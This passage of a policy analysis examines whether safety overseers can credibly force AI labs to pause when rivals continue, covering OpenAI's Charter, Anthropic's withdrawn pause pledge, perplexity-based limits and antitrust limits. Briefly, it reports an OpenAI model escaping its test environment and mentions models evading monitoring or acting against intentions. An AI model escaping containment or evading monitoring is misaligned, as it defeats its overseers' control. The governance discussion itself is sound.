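Overseers can also bargain over the wording of a lab's framework. OpenAI's safety committee could press the company to move its promise to stop development into the framework it wrote for SB 53. The attorney general could then seek a penalty whenever the company broke that promise, even if the committee's members had since changed their minds or lost their seats.

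## Promises to pause when rivals continue

An overseer who has won a promise to pause may still not want to enforce it. If the lab stops while a less careful rival continues, the rival may build the dangerous system anyway and win customers and researchers. Stopping the lab could then set back the mission the overseer is meant to protect.

Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer values stopping at 60 if rivals also stop and at 20 if they don't. Allowing the release is worth 40. If q is the chance that rivals stop, stopping is worth

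60q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 40q.

Stopping the release is worth more to the overseer than allowing it, which is worth 40, only if q is above one half. An overseer who puts q at 30% values stopping at 32 and should therefore allow the release. A chief executive who knows this can ignore a threat to stop it. Rivals thus weaken the overseer's position even though they take no part in the talks.

A binding agreement can make the threat credible again. If the overseer expects rivals to keep the agreement 90% of the time, stopping is worth 56. A law with inspections and heavy penalties might make rivals even more likely to comply, and it would also bind the lab's own leaders.

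The overseer could also make a pause conditional on rivals pausing too. If it could see what rivals did before deciding, it would pause when they paused and allow the release when they didn't, so it would never get less than 40. If it can't find out beforehand, it could pause briefly and watch. Suppose abandoning a failed pause leaves the overseer only 5 worse off than allowing the release at the start. It then gets 35 instead of 20 when rivals continue, and a pause is worth trying if the chance that they will pause is above one in five. But the overseer has to be able to tell whether rivals have paused, which is hard when labs train and use new models in private.

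### Good faith or a tactic

Leaders who sincerely want AI to be safe may share the overseer's worry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, warns that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

The same argument is useful to leaders who simply want to launch. Every lab can name a rival it considers less careful, so if all overseers accepted the argument, none would stop a release. Leaders also know more than part-time directors about their rivals' progress, and can exaggerate it.

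An overseer could test the leaders' sincerity by proposing a joint pause. Leaders whose only objection is that rivals would continue should welcome a pause that binds those rivals. If they still object, they have some other reason.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by continuing regardless of what the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone stopped. The overseer in the example doesn't face this dilemma, because it prefers to stop once it is confident that rivals will. Leaders who care mostly about profit might see a rival's pause as a chance to get ahead, so they would need a penalty for continuing as well as reassurance that rivals will stop.

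### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI's promise to stop applies only when stopping would do its mission little harm, because a careful rival would continue the work. It doesn't help an overseer worried about a careless rival. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and its leaders would have commercial reasons to say no.

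The 2025 restructuring agreements require the company to adopt the Charter as its operating principles. Not For Private Gain has nevertheless asked OpenAI to confirm that it still holds to the promise to stop and help a competitor, and to describe any preparations to keep it. In a more recent statement of principles, OpenAI expects to sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could involve a pause, but it is a looser commitment than the earlier promise.

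### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In 2023, Anthropic made a firmer promise that did not depend on what other labs did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two lists. The first sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

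Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies didn't show that the risk was high either. The federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

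Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful labs raced ahead. It withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it. That was more honest than leaving in place a promise it didn't expect to honour, but the pledge was meant for the moment when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why another lab should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. The withdrawal may also have weakened overseers at other labs, because a director deciding whether to demand a pause now has less reason to expect Anthropic to join it.

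The new policy does contain some conditional promises to delay:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

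Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, which may be the most dangerous case. In such a race, Anthropic can partly justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk other labs' models already pose. The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally approve the company's risk reports themselves. If a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the report. The leaders then have to put their argument about rivals in writing, and the trustees can reject it. The trustees have no direct say over ordinary releases.

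This power has weaknesses. The Anthropic employee in charge of the policy also decides how to interpret it, and so would presumably decide whether the analysis had played a major role. The trustees would depend largely on the company for information about its rivals. The board need only consult the trust before changing the policy, so the trustees couldn't stop it from removing their right of approval. It is unclear what advice they gave about dropping the original pledge.

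### Proposals for joint limits

By late 2026, the leaders of both companies were asking for limits that would also apply to their rivals. In November, Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

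Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They also argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

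Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve problems and write code through rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 did better on perplexity but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

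Kaplan also objected that a lab could change its training to make its perplexity look worse without making the model less capable. He added that a limit might push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

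Even if a lab honestly kept to a limit on perplexity, that might only slow its progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that, at the same perplexity, models still improved about half as fast as the leading models overall. The estimate comes from open-weight models, and Ivanov was unsure whether it would hold for the leading labs' private models.

Anthropic's chief executive prefers legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require audits, give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and limit how fast labs can use AI to improve AI. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

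These proposals leave different people in charge of stopping a lab and checking that it has stopped.

| Promise or proposal | Who could call a halt | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | Nobody specified |
| Anthropic's conditional promises | Its leaders, with the board and trust in some cases | Outside reviewers in some cases |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Each lab, unless they agree on an authority | Nobody specified |
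| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Possibly the evaluators who work inside the company |
| Amodei's proposed law | Presumably a government authority | Auditors and embedded evaluators |

Evaluators embedded in AI labs could make joint limits more believable, because they could see whether a lab was still training a model. A safety overseer would need them inside rival labs as well as its own lab.

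Foreign labs are a further difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported that the technology investor David Sacks argued a US agency for approving models would put the country at a disadvantage against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while continuing to restrict chip exports.

A domestic law could still make stopping a release worthwhile for an overseer. Suppose a pause by all American labs is worth 45 instead of 60 if Chinese labs carry on. Stopping is then better than allowing the release if the chance that American rivals will also stop is above 80%. An enforced law could give an overseer that much confidence, though an informal understanding might not. If the overseer thinks Chinese labs are close enough to make an American pause worth less than 40, no domestic law would make stopping worthwhile.

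### The antitrust question

An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, but Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

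US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors but generally lets each company decide how fast to work. A lab acting alone can publish its perplexity figures or adopt a limit with little legal risk, but a contract in which several labs agree to stop training would be much riskier.

The law may therefore lead labs to make separate pledges, which they can withdraw, as Anthropic did. If the chance that rivals will stop rises from 30% to 45% because of their pledges, the overseer in the first example should still allow the release. A contract that raised the chance to 90% would change the overseer's decision, but labs might not dare to sign one.

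An antitrust waiver has risks too, because companies could use safety talks to protect their profits or keep out smaller competitors. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about one in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would largely avoid the problem, since labs that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other.

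### What one lab's pause can achieve

A lab with a clear lead can pause without letting a rival overtake it. If it is six months ahead and stops for three, it is still three months ahead when it resumes. Stopping alone might then be worth 45 to the overseer instead of 20, so pausing would be better for the overseer than allowing the release, whether or not rivals also pause.

A pause might also persuade rivals to stop. Amodei argues that labs copy each other's good practices, partly because they compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. If stopping first raises the chance of rivals stopping from 30% to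 55%, it is worth 42, and the overseer should stop. But a lab gives up much less by publishing a framework than by halting a model, so rivals may be less willing to copy a pause.

Pausing can also put pressure on governments. When Amodei called for stricter regulation in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Officials may take a warning more seriously from a lab that has given up revenue by pausing.

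Labs have recently paused for short periods without their rivals. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after a model escaped its test environment. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It says it paused again in September, "at a real competitive cost". Yet Mowshowitz thinks its main rival, Anthropic, struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter.

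Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). On the morning Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Investors evidently didn't see a few weeks' delay as a disaster, but they might react differently if overseers imposed a year-long pause against the leaders' wishes.

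Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days for each model while its rivals are free to continue. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants labs to stop altogether, considers this hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once it began improving itself rapidly. The waits would then add up to 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for each model, at least four times Anthropic's 14 days.
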